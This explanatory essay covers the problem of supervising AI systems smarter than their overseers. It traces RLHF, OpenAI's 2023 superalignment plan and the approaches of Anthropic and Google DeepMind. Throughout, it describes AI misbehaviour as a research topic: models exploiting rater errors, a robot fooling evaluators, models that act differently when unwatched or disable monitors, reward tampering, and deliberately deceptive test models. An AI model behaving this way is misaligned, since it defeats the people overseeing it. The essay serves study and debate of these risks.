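# Supervising AI systems smarter than their overseers: the problem AI labs put first in 2023 and 2024

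## Training by human feedback, and why it was expected to fail on smarter systems

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Much of it relies on human judgement. People rate what a system produces, and developers use the ratings to adjust the system. In July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said the field's central unsolved problem was how people could keep supervising AI systems once those systems became much smarter than they are. The problem has since been known as superalignment. The worry was older than the announcement, and several of the people who had raised it had also helped invent the method of training AI systems on human ratings.

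Training by human feedback is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a number as a reward, and shifts towards whatever earns higher numbers. In a video game the number is the score. Most useful work has no score, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that people could supply one indirectly. A person watched pairs of video clips of a simulated robot, each clip a second or two long, and picked whichever looked more like a backflip. About 900 choices were enough to teach the robot to do one. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the choices took less than an hour of human time, while the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated practice.

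An hour of human judgement can cover 70 hours of practice because a second neural network, the reward model, scores the practice instead of the human. The reward model learns from the human's choices to predict what the human would prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the same idea in three steps to GPT-3, its language model at the time.

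1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same request. (A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons.) From rankings on some 33,000 requests the researchers trained a reward model, which takes in a request and an answer and returns a single number.
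3. The language model answered another 31,000 requests, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning pushed the language model towards higher scores. No human labelled anything at this stage.

The reward model's numbers have a definite meaning. Training fits them so that the gap between two scores gives the odds of a rater preferring one answer to the other:

odds that a rater prefers A to B = e^(score of A − score of B)

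A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of 2.2 means nine to one. In the last step the researchers also subtracted a penalty, weighted by a constant β, for drifting from the model produced by the first step. They did this because a model trained hard enough to score well will produce answers that the reward model overrates.

In 85 per cent of comparisons, contractors preferred the largest of the new models, called InstructGPT, to plain GPT-3. They even preferred a version less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. But contractors agreed with each other only 72.6 per cent of the time, on everyday requests that a layperson can follow. Some of the disagreement is presumably a matter of taste.

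### What goes wrong when the rater falls behind

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gave an example of where human feedback stops working, in which a model more capable than any human programmer writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would need 5,000 hours, about two and a half working years, to read it once, and RLHF needs thousands of human judgments.

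Raters may be unable to tell a good program from a bad one. If a model offers two versions, one sound and one with a hole that lets outsiders move money, and the raters see no difference, their votes split evenly. The gap in scores is then zero, training pushes neither way, and the model keeps whatever tendency it had to write such holes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, placed this at the far end of a scale that runs from tasks people can do, through tasks they can't do but can judge, such as the backflip, to tasks where answers have flaws too subtle for a person to detect. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, called such work "beyond human scale" and gave economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples.

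Raters who are confidently wrong do more damage than raters who are unsure, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model sometimes writes programs that hide the error message when a payment fails and keep running. The flaw is easy to miss, and in a demonstration such a program looks cleaner than one that reports its failures. Suppose also that the model writes these programs 5 per cent of the time before RLHF, and that the raters make 1,000 comparisons and get 90 of them wrong.

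If the 90 mistakes fall at random, the error-reporting program still wins about 91 of every 100 comparisons against the error-hiding one, and the reward model scores it 2.3 points higher. Under the penalty, the language model's best strategy is to multiply the odds of the higher-scoring kind of program by e^(score gap ÷ β). With β at 0.5, that factor is about 100, so training still cuts the share of error-hiding programs from 5 per cent to roughly 0.05 per cent despite the mistakes.

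The same 90 mistakes could instead all occur in one kind of comparison. Raters correctly judge 900 comparisons where the difference is plain. In the other 100, they choose between a program that reports errors and one that hides them, and they choose the error-hiding program 90 times. Their overall error rate is still 9 per cent, but the reward model now scores the error-hiding program 2.2 points higher. This multiplies its odds by 81 and raises its share of the model's output from 5 per cent to 81 per cent. Halving the penalty raises the share to 99.7 per cent. The exact figures mean little, because the calculation assumes that training reaches its optimum and that the two kinds of program are otherwise alike. The direction of the effect does not depend on the exact figures. Training makes a mistake that raters make in about one comparison in eleven into something the model does almost every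 time.

So it matters which kind of mistake real raters make. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that a rater answers at random 10 per cent of the time, whatever the clips show, which is the harmless kind of mistake. Burns and colleagues point out that when a task is beyond a supervisor's ability, its errors depend on the particular case, which makes them much harder to correct for than uniform noise. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) warns that advanced AI systems may also learn to exploit people's biases.

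This had already happened in a small way in the 2017 experiments. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object fooled the human evaluators by putting its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. OpenAI's researchers dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to help the evaluators judge depth. They could do that because they saw what had gone wrong. With the payments program, someone would have to find the flaw before knowing what aid the raters needed.

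A related fault, which is easier to fix, occurs when raters would have judged correctly but the reward model has learned their judgments badly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a case from Atari games in which researchers froze the reward model and trained a new agent against it. The predicted score climbed while the true score plummeted. The fix is to keep collecting human comparisons during training so that people can catch the exploit and mark it down, but this works only for exploits they notice. If raters prefer programs that hide their errors, fresh comparisons from them would just reinforce the reward model's mistake.

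Even flawless raters would not be enough if the model could tell when it was being supervised. Leike and colleagues called this the "absent supervisor" problem and listed it among the things a solution must prevent. An agent has an incentive to cheat when nobody is watching, and to disable whatever monitors it. In the payments case, the model would write careful code whenever a request looked like part of a rating exercise, and different code for a real bank. The raters would never find out, because they would see only the code written for raters. In 2018 this was a prediction based on incentives, with little observed behaviour to support it. In the same paper, Leike and colleagues also discussed agents that tamper with the process that computes their reward. They conceded that the existing examples, such as a way of running arbitrary code from inside Super Mario World, were somewhat contrived.

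### Better judgement, or generalization beyond it

Researchers have pursued two approaches to this problem. One is scalable oversight, which means improving the rater's judgement, usually by giving the rater AI help. The other is to accept that the judgement will be flawed and rely on the model to generalize beyond it.

For the payments program, scalable oversight might mean an AI assistant that searches the code and shows the rater suspicious passages with an explanation. Under the other approach, people would rate only programs short enough to check, perhaps a few hundred lines, and developers would hope that the model applied the same standard to a million. Burns and colleagues argue that this might work because a model that can write complicated code should already have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked, so people would only need to draw out that knowledge rather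 than teach it. They also caution that the most direct way for a model to fit a supervisor's ratings is to copy the supervisor, including the mistakes. In the invented example above, the model would learn that raters like programs that hide errors.

It is not obvious how either approach would handle a model that behaves differently when unwatched. An assistant inspects the same programs that the raters see, and such a model's watched behaviour does not generalize to its unwatched behaviour.

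The term "scalable oversight" has changed in meaning. It comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and five co-authors, where the problem was a shortage of human time. Their example was an office-cleaning robot whose user could judge its work well after a few hours of inspection, but could not spend hours on every training example. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), by Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, uses the term for supervising systems that may outperform us "on most skills relevant to the task at hand", so the shortage is of human competence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents both definitions, giving the 2016 one as the effective use of limited human oversight. A survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), covers both the cost of frequent evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating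 complex behaviour.

RLHF went a long way towards solving the 2016 version of the problem. The 2017 experiments needed human feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions, and the researchers said this made human oversight practical. A reward model reduces the number of judgements people have to make, but its own judgements cannot be any better than the raters'.

### Proposals from 2018 to 2022

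Within eighteen months, some of the same researchers had published three proposals for the version that remained. In debate, proposed by Irving and colleagues, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human picks the winner. Irving and colleagues use a puzzle about counting prime numbers to show how this could extend what a weak judge can do, and the same method works on the payments program. One debater claims that exactly 412 of the million lines move money, and gives a count for each half of the code. If the total is false, at least one of the half-counts is also false, and the opponent names it. The first debater must then split that half and give a count for each part, and the process repeats. After 20 rounds, a single line is left. The judge reads it, having done nothing harder than addition up to that point.

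The mathematical case for debate is an analogy with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who can only check a proposed answer can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With a perfectly played debate, the same judge can settle problems in PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. "AI safety via debate" stresses that these are only analogies. In practice, debate depends on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which it treats as an empirical matter. For that to hold for the payments program, an opponent has to find the hole and then make a person see it.

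Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard question into easier ones and gives those to copies of the current model. The model then trains on the answers that the person and the copies produce together, and the cycle repeats with a slightly better model. The researchers tested this on five toy problems with a hand-coded algorithm in place of the person, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can break up real work this way.

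Recursive reward modelling, proposed by Leike and colleagues, then at DeepMind, uses AI agents to help people rate more capable agents. An agent trained by human feedback on a narrow task, such as checking one module of the payments program, helps the user to rate a more capable agent on a broader task, and that agent helps with the next. The scheme depends on evaluating an outcome being easier than producing the right behaviour, which Leike and colleagues assumed was true for many tasks. They left open whether a small mistake by one agent would lead to larger mistakes by later ones. They also warned that the user must check every aspect of the work, since the next agent might push an unchecked aspect in any direction.

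*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still lists amplification and recursive reward modelling among the field's methods, alongside newer ones such as feedback from an AI that follows written principles. But as of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented case of a frontier lab using such oversight protocols in production.

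By August 2022 OpenAI had adopted this argument as company policy. Jan Leike had joined the company by then, and *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which he wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, said that RLHF has "a fundamental limitation" because it assumes that people can accurately evaluate what the AI system does. It warned that models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear. The three considered RLHF a core building block but did not expect it to be sufficient for artificial general intelligence. They planned to train AI systems with human feedback, to train them to assist human evaluation, and to train them to do alignment research.

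The last and boldest of these was to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people. Nobody knew a method of alignment that would keep working indefinitely as systems improved, and OpenAI thought one would be very hard to find. The system would look for better methods while human researchers moved to reviewing its work. This plan relies again on the 2018 assumption, here that alignment research is substantially easier to evaluate than to produce. That may be true, but the same document gives finding all the flaws in a large codebase or a scientific paper as examples of work that people will struggle to evaluate. OpenAI also warned that the least capable model able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if it were not properly aligned. Within a year, the company had made such an automated researcher the first goal of its superalignment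 plan.

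## OpenAI's announcement of July 2023

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new research team and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist of OpenAI, would lead the team with Jan Leike. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the two wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to the disempowerment or even extinction of humanity, and that OpenAI had no solution for steering or controlling it. The company pledged a fifth of its secured compute to the problem.

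The case for the team rests on a short argument:

1. Current alignment methods, such as RLHF, rely on people's ability to supervise AI.
2. People will not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves.
3. Therefore current methods will not scale to superintelligence.

Leike defended both premises that summer in an interview with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity. He said people could mostly still judge ChatGPT's answers, but AI systems would improve and people would not. He thought RLHF already did some harm wherever the model's knowledge differed from the rater's. Raters who believe something false reward the model for repeating it. If the model has learned a fact of biology that the rater has never heard of, the rater can't reliably reward it for stating that fact, so the model learns to leave the fact out.

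The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the two premises, because a model might generalize beyond its supervisor's judgement. The argument needs a further premise about how models generalize to rule that out, and Leike and Sutskever put something close to one in a footnote. They wrote that other assumptions could also break down, such as favourable generalization during deployment or models' inability to detect and undermine supervision during training. In 2018, Leike had warned about models that undermine their supervision as part of the "absent supervisor" problem, but the announcement's main text barely mentions this risk.

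Zvi Mowshowitz's long and mostly sceptical commentary, *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), gave this part of the announcement an A+. His one correction was that the footnote should have said these assumptions "will" break down, not that they "could".

Another footnote explains why OpenAI targeted superintelligence and not artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system about as capable as people across most kinds of work. OpenAI was very unsure how fast the technology would develop, so it chose the more difficult target. According to a third footnote, solving the problem would include convincing machine learning and safety researchers, with evidence and arguments, that OpenAI had solved it. Leike gave the reason in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast on AI risk: people easily convince themselves of whatever they have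 an incentive to believe.

One of Wiblin's listeners asked whether OpenAI would commit to that standard by refusing to deploy systems above some level of capability until scientists broadly agreed that they were aligned. Leike replied that OpenAI would have to convince the scientific community in the end, because the world wouldn't let it build something catastrophically dangerous. He was predicting that others would stop OpenAI, not committing it to wait, and the announcement doesn't contain such a commitment either.

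### The deadline, and OpenAI's earlier statements

The four-year deadline fell in mid-2027. Leike told Wiblin that the date was a compromise, since nobody knew how much time there would be and the team wanted a deadline that was ambitious but achievable. He gave Filan a rough timetable in which the team should know after two years which techniques it would use to align an automated researcher, with mostly engineering left to do. After three years the automated researcher should be mostly finished. This allowed about two years for research on a problem that OpenAI had said in the announcement needed scientific breakthroughs.

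A play-money prediction market that Filan mentioned put the chance of success at 15 per cent. Leike's estimate was 85 per cent, up from about 60 per cent a year earlier. He pointed out that the market's figure was for success within four years, while his was for some version of the plan eventually working.

Leike said that if the team missed its deadline, it would have to tell the public. Wiblin asked what would happen if AI had by then become dangerously capable and alignment had lagged behind. Leike answered that the team would publish its evidence and argue for slowing down, and that all the leading labs would have to be involved. Inside OpenAI, the nonprofit board had final authority and could refuse to deploy a model regardless of the commercial reasons to deploy it.

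OpenAI had published two earlier statements on the subject that year. "Planning for AGI and beyond", from February, warned that an AGI able to accelerate its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly. It also said that a slower takeoff (the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI) would be easier to make safe. "Governance of superintelligence", from May, proposed an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, an idea that Leike repeated to Wiblin. The July announcement also said that the world would need new institutions, and then dealt with the technical problem.

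The July plan is in tension with the wish for a slow takeoff. Filan asked whether multiplying the alignment workforce by ten or a hundred would feed the loop of self-improvement that OpenAI had warned about. Leike replied, "I mean, it really has to, right?" He thought a fast takeoff was reasonably likely whatever his team did, and that human researchers would then have no chance of keeping up, but automated ones might do the equivalent of thousands of years of work every week.

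### How the plan was supposed to work

OpenAI's immediate goal was a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The company would run it on vast amounts of compute and use it to align more capable systems, one step at a time. Leike had been working towards this for a while. Buteau's *Lessons from Jan Leike*, a collection of Leike's remarks, quotes a March 2022 post about an "alignment MVP". MVP, or "minimal viable product", is a start-up term for the simplest useful version of a product, which in this case would help find all the other alignment solutions.

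Leike pictured a machine taking over one type of task after another, rather than replacing employees one by one, until it did 99 or 99.9 per cent of the work. The remaining fraction matters because people's time limits how much research gets done. If people must still do one task in ten, they can get through at most ten times as much research as before, and if they must do only one in a thousand, at most a thousand times as much.

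Some of these tasks are ordinary machine learning, such as running experiments and looking at the results, and Leike expected the rest of the industry to automate them anyway. His team would focus on work specific to alignment, such as deciding which experiments would improve oversight. He told Wiblin that other people would make a system smart enough for research, and that his team's job was to be ready with a way of making it trustworthy. OpenAI had already tried using GPT-4 for alignment research and found it wasn't much help.

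Leike said he did not know how to align a system vastly smarter than humans ("I don't have an answer"). He said that perhaps nobody alive could solve that problem, but that people only needed to align the next generation of AI, which he called GPT-N+1. The reasoning resembles a proof by induction, which establishes a first case and then shows that each case leads to the next. If human researchers can align a system as capable as themselves, that system should be able to align its successor, and so on up to superintelligence. At every step, people must be confident that the new system is aligned enough to do the next round of research.

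The first automated researcher would be about as smart as the people checking it, whereas the announcement's opening argument concerns systems much smarter than their supervisors. The checkers would struggle mainly with the volume of the researcher's work. Leike talked about millions of virtual workers, and no team could read everything they produced. This problem is closer to the 2016 meaning of scalable oversight, a shortage of human time, with the added worry that the workers might be lying.

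Mowshowitz compared the chain of systems to a game of telephone, in which each system passes its flaws on to the next. If, for illustration, each handover had a 95 per cent chance of preserving alignment, the chance of it surviving ten handovers would be about 60 per cent. At 99 per cent per handover, it would be about 90 per cent. This calculation assumes that nobody finds and repairs flaws along the way, but Leike expected people to do so. He said it was an oversimplification to imagine pressing a button and doing whatever the system advised. He expected researchers to examine the results at each stage, publish them and ask outsiders for their opinion, with better tools each time. Whether flaws build up or get repaired depends on whether the tools improve as fast as the systems do, and neither man could offer evidence about that.

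To align the first automated researcher, OpenAI proposed to train it, check it, and then test the checks.

Training would rely on both of the older approaches, AI help for human raters and generalization from tasks that people can supervise. AI help is meant to make the second premise of the opening argument false, because a person with a good assistant might be a reliable supervisor. Generalization is meant to avoid the argument's conclusion even if that premise is true.

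Leike also had a way to measure whether an assistant was failing to report flaws it could detect. Researchers plant a flaw in a piece of code, train one copy of a model to tell the flawed version from the original, and ask another copy to describe any problems it sees. Suppose the first copy picks out the flawed version 90 times in 100, and the second describes the flaw only 60 times. Lucky guesses aside, the model can detect about 30 flaws that it doesn't report. Leike called this difference the discriminator-critique gap. He liked the method because it can work on tasks where no expert knows the right answer, provided people can confirm that the altered version is worse.

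The checks were automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. Leike insisted on keeping them out of training, since a model trained to pass a test will pass it whether or not it is aligned. As an example of looking inside models, he pointed to recent work in which OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain what each of the roughly 300,000 neurons in GPT-2, a much older model, responds to. Each explanation's score depended on how well a model could use it to predict the neuron's activity. One neuron, for example, responded to things related to Canada. Most of the explanations were poor, and Leike thought that understanding a model's internals was neither necessary nor sufficient for aligning it. He still thought researchers would be crazy not to study those internals, since they had what amounted to a perfect brain scanner.

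To test its checks, the team would train deceptive models and see whether the checks caught them. The deception would have a harmless aim, such as getting a person to say a catchphrase or running a line of code that does nothing. Leike compared this to hiring someone to break into your building and shake your hand. He wanted to know how much help a model needed before it could lie consistently enough to get past every check. If it needed a lot, that would be some reassurance about models that nobody had trained to lie.

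Mowshowitz thought this was the wrong thing to test for, because the dangerous misalignments are the ones developers didn't anticipate, in systems more capable than whatever is inspecting them. He also argued that automated searches would select against the problems they could detect and leave the rest. Leike's rule about keeping checks out of training partly answers this, but it doesn't cover a developer who finds a problem, retrains the model and checks again until nothing shows up, which also selects for models that pass.

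### Whether the researcher must already be aligned

The plan looks circular, because it uses an AI system to solve alignment, but nobody should rely on that system's research unless it is already aligned. Filan told Leike that an automated researcher would have to be creative, able to plan, and very good at thinking about how AI systems go wrong, which sounded like a dangerous combination. He asked what would be left for it to solve if people could align it.

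Leike answered that a good deal would be left. A superintelligence would be faster and far more capable, would work in every field and not just alignment research, and would require much more certainty than a set of experiments can give. He hoped that its alignment might come with some kind of mathematical guarantee. The automated researcher would need less certainty. It could do small, well-defined tasks, such as suggesting a follow-up experiment to a paper, and so wouldn't need long-term goals. It could also be less capable than the best system OpenAI knew how to build, because it didn't have to compete with anyone's product.

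Filan objected that choosing the next experiment requires some idea of the whole project. Leike said people could write the broader goal into the instructions and rate each suggestion as it came, without training the model on how the whole project turned out. That may keep the training focused on the short term, though the system would still need to understand the long-term goal. Mowshowitz doubted that alignment research could be separated from other abilities. He thought it draws on such general skills that a human-level alignment researcher would be an AGI and could also make AI more capable.

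Leike's answer isn't circular, because making a system reliable at one kind of research is a smaller job than aligning a superintelligence. But the plan assumes that people can tell whether the system is doing honest research or only pretending to, and in 2023 nobody knew how to do that.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined at length whether AI could safely do this work. He thought that "we have a real shot" but that there were many ways to fail. In April 2025, he told an audience at Anthropic that safe automation was basically the key question for solving alignment. He borrowed the term "alignment MVP" for an AI system that does alignment research as well as the top human experts. One reason to want such a system was that AI might advance too quickly for human researchers to keep up. The dangers he identified included people misjudging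 the research, AI systems secretly sabotaging it, and a shortage of time or resources.

Carlsmith proposed starting with empirical research, where experiments give feedback, and using the results to make progress on conceptual questions that are harder to judge. People would then depend less on the system's honesty for work they could test. However, a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that research into making AI more capable has objective measures of success, ultimately revenue, and that anyone who fails at it can try again. Alignment, the commenter says, depends on fallible human judgement, and a failure may be permanent.

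If that is right, automation will help capabilities research more than alignment research. Leike had expected the opposite, reasoning that alignment had far fewer people and so would gain more if automation helped both fields equally.

### Whether deception or goals are the harder problem

The announcement presents the problem as one of supervision. A critic could reply that the harder problem is how a system behaves when no one is supervising it, since even flawless raters could end up with a system that has the wrong goals. *AISN #14*, a July 2023 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, treated the two problems as one, explaining that a superintelligent system might deceive its supervisors into giving it positive feedback. The two problems need different remedies because AI help for raters covers only the behaviour that raters see.

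Leike largely accepted this. He told Wiblin that the team's fundamental job was to distinguish a system that wants to help from one that only pretends to, even though "both of these systems look exactly the same when we're looking". He worried less about making a system more aligned than about knowing how aligned it was. No one would be keen to deploy a system they knew wanted to take over, but he worried about a case where most experts thought a system was probably safe, a few didn't, and every week of delay cost the company a fortune.

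Wiblin also said that language models were getting better at knowing what people want, and asked whether there was any evidence that they cared. Leike called the point "really important" but offered no such evidence. He said that understanding what people want was a good first step, and that his team was trying to solve the problem of getting models to care. In the conversation with Filan, he imagined a highly competent sociopath who knows exactly what people want and decides not to do it.

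The objection succeeds against the announcement's opening argument, which suggests that better judges were all anyone needed. It has less force against the plan, which included checks and models deliberately trained to deceive because Leike expected that good supervision might not be enough. But the plan had no method for giving a model the right goals beyond rewarding good behaviour and hoping that it generalized.

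### Whether superintelligence was too speculative

Other readers doubted there was a problem to solve. Two days after the announcement, Crouse (2023) wrote in *OpenAI Is Hiring Researchers to Wrangle ‘Superintelligent’ AI* that the threat "may or may not be science fiction". OpenAI itself admitted that superintelligence seemed far off.

The three-line argument is about what would happen to current methods if such systems existed, and only the deadline depends on their arriving soon. Leike said he would rather solve the problem too early than too late. Slow progress in AI would give the team more time, but the effort might still have taken people away from more immediate problems. One of Wiblin's listeners asked why OpenAI didn't first make GPT-4 impossible to trick into breaking its own rules. Leike replied that such work should continue but wouldn't help much with the harder problem. The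 announcement also described the new team as an addition to OpenAI's existing work on misuse, bias and disinformation.

It is hard for a team to measure its progress on systems that don't exist. When Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, asked how the team would know if it was failing, Leike said that it would track progress on each part of its research, watch how quickly AI was developing, and see how well aligning GPT-5 went. Mowshowitz called using current models as a yardstick "fatal". A method might work on GPT-5 and fail on something smarter, or fail on GPT-5 only because GPT-5 wasn't capable enough for it.

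Leike conceded to Wiblin that the techniques that mattered in the end might not work well on GPT-5 yet. But he thought that a team making no progress on real systems would struggle to show that it was making any. His argument seems reasonable but limited. The team would learn that something was wrong if its methods failed on GPT-5, but it would learn much less about superintelligence if they worked.

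### Whether checking research is easier than producing it

Most of Leike's replies return to the assumption from 2018 that evaluating work is easier than producing it. If that holds for alignment research, people can check the system's solutions instead of trusting them. His many examples include a shopper who can pick a good smartphone without being able to build one, an employer who can tell whether an employee is doing the job, and reviewers who spend much less time on a paper than its authors did.

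Even if research is easier to check than to produce, people could still have too much to check. Suppose a paper takes 1,000 hours to write and 10 hours to review. If automation multiplies a researcher's output by a thousand, he or she can produce a thousand papers in the 1,000 hours that one used to take, and reviewing them takes 10,000 hours. People would need AI to do most of the reviewing, so the plan again depends on AI systems that they can trust. Wiblin asked whether one person overseeing a million AI workers might lose touch with what was going on. Leike answered, "But this is the problem we're trying to solve, right?"

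Mowshowitz objected to comparing hours, because most of the time spent on a paper goes into running things and writing them up, and doesn't show how hard the thinking was. He compared this to spending 20 hours painting a house and 20 seconds deciding whether the colour looks good. Leike had written in an earlier essay that reviewers agree on whether to accept a paper only 77 per cent of the time, and Mowshowitz concluded from this that at least one verdict in eight must be wrong. (The minimum is nearer one in nine, if every paper has a right verdict and each disagreement contains one mistake.) Checking that is easy on average also gives little protection against a deceptive system, which will cheat on the tasks that are hard to check.

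Leike himself gave some of the evidence against the assumption. He mentioned that fake research had sometimes gone undetected for decades. In preliminary experiments at OpenAI, people who couldn't program tried to find problems in code with an AI assistant's help, and "they didn't even know how to ask the right questions". He also said that alignment researchers disagreed about so much that he wouldn't trust their verdicts as ground truth. This evidence is consistent with checking research being easier than producing good research, but it suggests that checking may still be too hard.

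In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute criticized the kind of plan that OpenAI had announced. One of them is Geoffrey Irving, who had helped propose debate in 2018. In the version of the plan they describe, developers build AI agents to do empirical alignment work and confirm that the agents aren't secretly pursuing goals of their own. They argue that even honest agents could produce a convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessment, because much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. People could then deploy a misaligned system by accident. This is an argument about what could happen, but it means that developers can't assume an honest research system would be enough.

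Filan had seen a related danger in 2023. People training an assistant to write critiques may reward critiques that merely sound good, and then use that assistant to train a better one. Each round could make the critiques more persuasive without making them more accurate. Leike agreed that whether this happens was one of the main things to find out about scalable oversight. He proposed to measure it by training a deceptive model and checking whether the oversight caught it. But that would only test for deliberate deception, and an assistant can learn to write persuasive nonsense without trying to deceive anyone.

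## What Anthropic and Google DeepMind said the hard problem was

Two of OpenAI's main competitors, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also expected people to have trouble judging the work of AI systems more capable than themselves. But both listed other problems too and doubted that better supervision would be enough.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* appeared on 8 March 2023, four months before OpenAI's announcement. It compares the difficulty to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice struggles to spot a grandmaster's. People supervising a system far more competent than human experts would be in the novice's position, and the consequences could be dire if the system's goals conflicted with theirs. Anthropic called this the technical alignment problem.

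Anthropic thought current methods might turn out to be good enough, whereas OpenAI would conclude in July that they "will not scale to superintelligence". Anthropic said that building safe advanced AI could be anything from very easy to impossible, and described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, RLHF and Constitutional AI (in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written rules) are already largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse, automation and shifts in international power. In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is plausible but enough research can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, people cannot control a system that is broadly more capable than they are, and should not build one.

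Anthropic and OpenAI may disagree less than they appear to. Anthropic describes its optimistic scenario in terms of "advanced AI" without saying how far beyond human ability that is, while OpenAI deliberately focused on AI far beyond human ability.

Anthropic gave several reasons for not betting on one scenario. Its researchers found it very difficult to predict how even near-future AI systems would behave, and harder still to predict how safe later ones would be. They regarded their own research plans as short-term bets and had little attachment to them. They also warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed, so a lab whose models behaved well couldn't be sure which scenario it was in. Anthropic therefore wanted better ways to measure a system's safety as well as to improve it. If safety methods kept failing, the measurements would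 help to persuade everyone else to stop.

Scalable oversight was one of Anthropic's six research directions. Anthropic's definition of the problem covered both meanings of the term, a shortage of human time and of human competence, and added that the system might fool people. The company thought this was "likely to be a central issue" in training safe systems. It also believed that the only way to get enough supervision would be to have AI systems partly supervise themselves or help people supervise them, a claim as strong as any in OpenAI's announcement.

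Anthropic wrote that scaling supervision "may be the most promising approach" for systems that exceed human abilities, and a few paragraphs later it used almost the same words about process-oriented learning. Process-oriented learning rewards a model for the steps it takes instead of the result. With the payments program from earlier, people would approve each design decision as the model explained it, and wouldn't score the finished million lines at all. Anthropic saw this as a path to systems somewhat beyond human level. It depends on people being able to follow the explanations, so it doesn't fully solve the supervision problem.

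Anthropic's "big, risky bet" was on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network into algorithms that people can understand. Its reason for the bet is the clearest evidence that it didn't regard supervision as the whole problem. Even if scalable oversight and process-oriented learning both succeeded, a model that appeared aligned under very hard tests could either be aligned or be deceptive enough to pass them. Anthropic considered it nearly impossible to tell these apart by other methods, and "merely very difficult" with interpretability. Leike described the same worry to Wiblin that summer.

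Anthropic didn't set a deadline or pledge a share of its computing capacity. It expected to move resources around as it learned which scenario it was in, and because it thought the problem might be unsolvable, it could not easily promise a solution by a certain year. It did plan to commit publicly to not developing models beyond a certain level of capability unless it could meet safety standards. OpenAI's immediate goal was to build an automated researcher, whereas Anthropic mentioned AI help with alignment research only as a benefit of making models more honest and easier to correct.

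The essay was still on Anthropic's website in 2026, but that is weak evidence that the company's priorities had stayed the same for three years.

### What Google DeepMind means by amplified oversight

Google DeepMind's closest equivalent to scalable oversight is called amplified oversight. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) listed it among three "big bets" that the company's main team on existential risk from AI had made over the previous year and a half. The other two were mechanistic interpretability and "frontier safety", which includes testing whether a model is capable of causing a catastrophe. The summary first appeared in August 2024, so the bets went back to early 2023, before OpenAI's announcement. In the comments on the post, an author estimated that the team had 30 to 50 people, depending on who was counted.

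Amplified oversight aims to give feedback on a single output that is as good as a person could give if they understood all the AI system's reasons for producing it and had unlimited time to reflect on the right decision. Google DeepMind's researchers avoided the usual term, "scalable oversight", because their goal did not necessarily include supervising large numbers of outputs, which they treated as a separate problem called monitoring. Their terms separate the two meanings of scalable oversight, which can refer to a shortage of human competence (amplified oversight) or of human time (monitoring).

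*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to an AI system that writes legal contracts several thousand pages long. A second system would point to a flaw in a few lines, and a person would only have to decide whether that flaw was real. This helps most with flaws that fit into a few lines. Shah and colleagues acknowledged that a system might sometimes act on patterns in a large dataset that nobody could put into words, and that oversight would have to account for these patterns too.

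In a 2025 paper, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the problem much as OpenAI had. They wrote that "a key challenge in almost any alignment plan" is telling good outputs from bad ones once a model's capabilities exceed its overseers'. They asked the reader to imagine a person trying to rate a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. They expected the difficulty to grow as the capability gap widened, and they made good oversight the first step of their strategy against misalignment.

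### Why oversight was only part of Google DeepMind's plan

The paper addressed both misalignment and misuse, where a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Judging a model's answers better won't stop a criminal from stealing the model, so Shah and colleagues proposed other measures for misuse, such as vetting users and securing the model's files.

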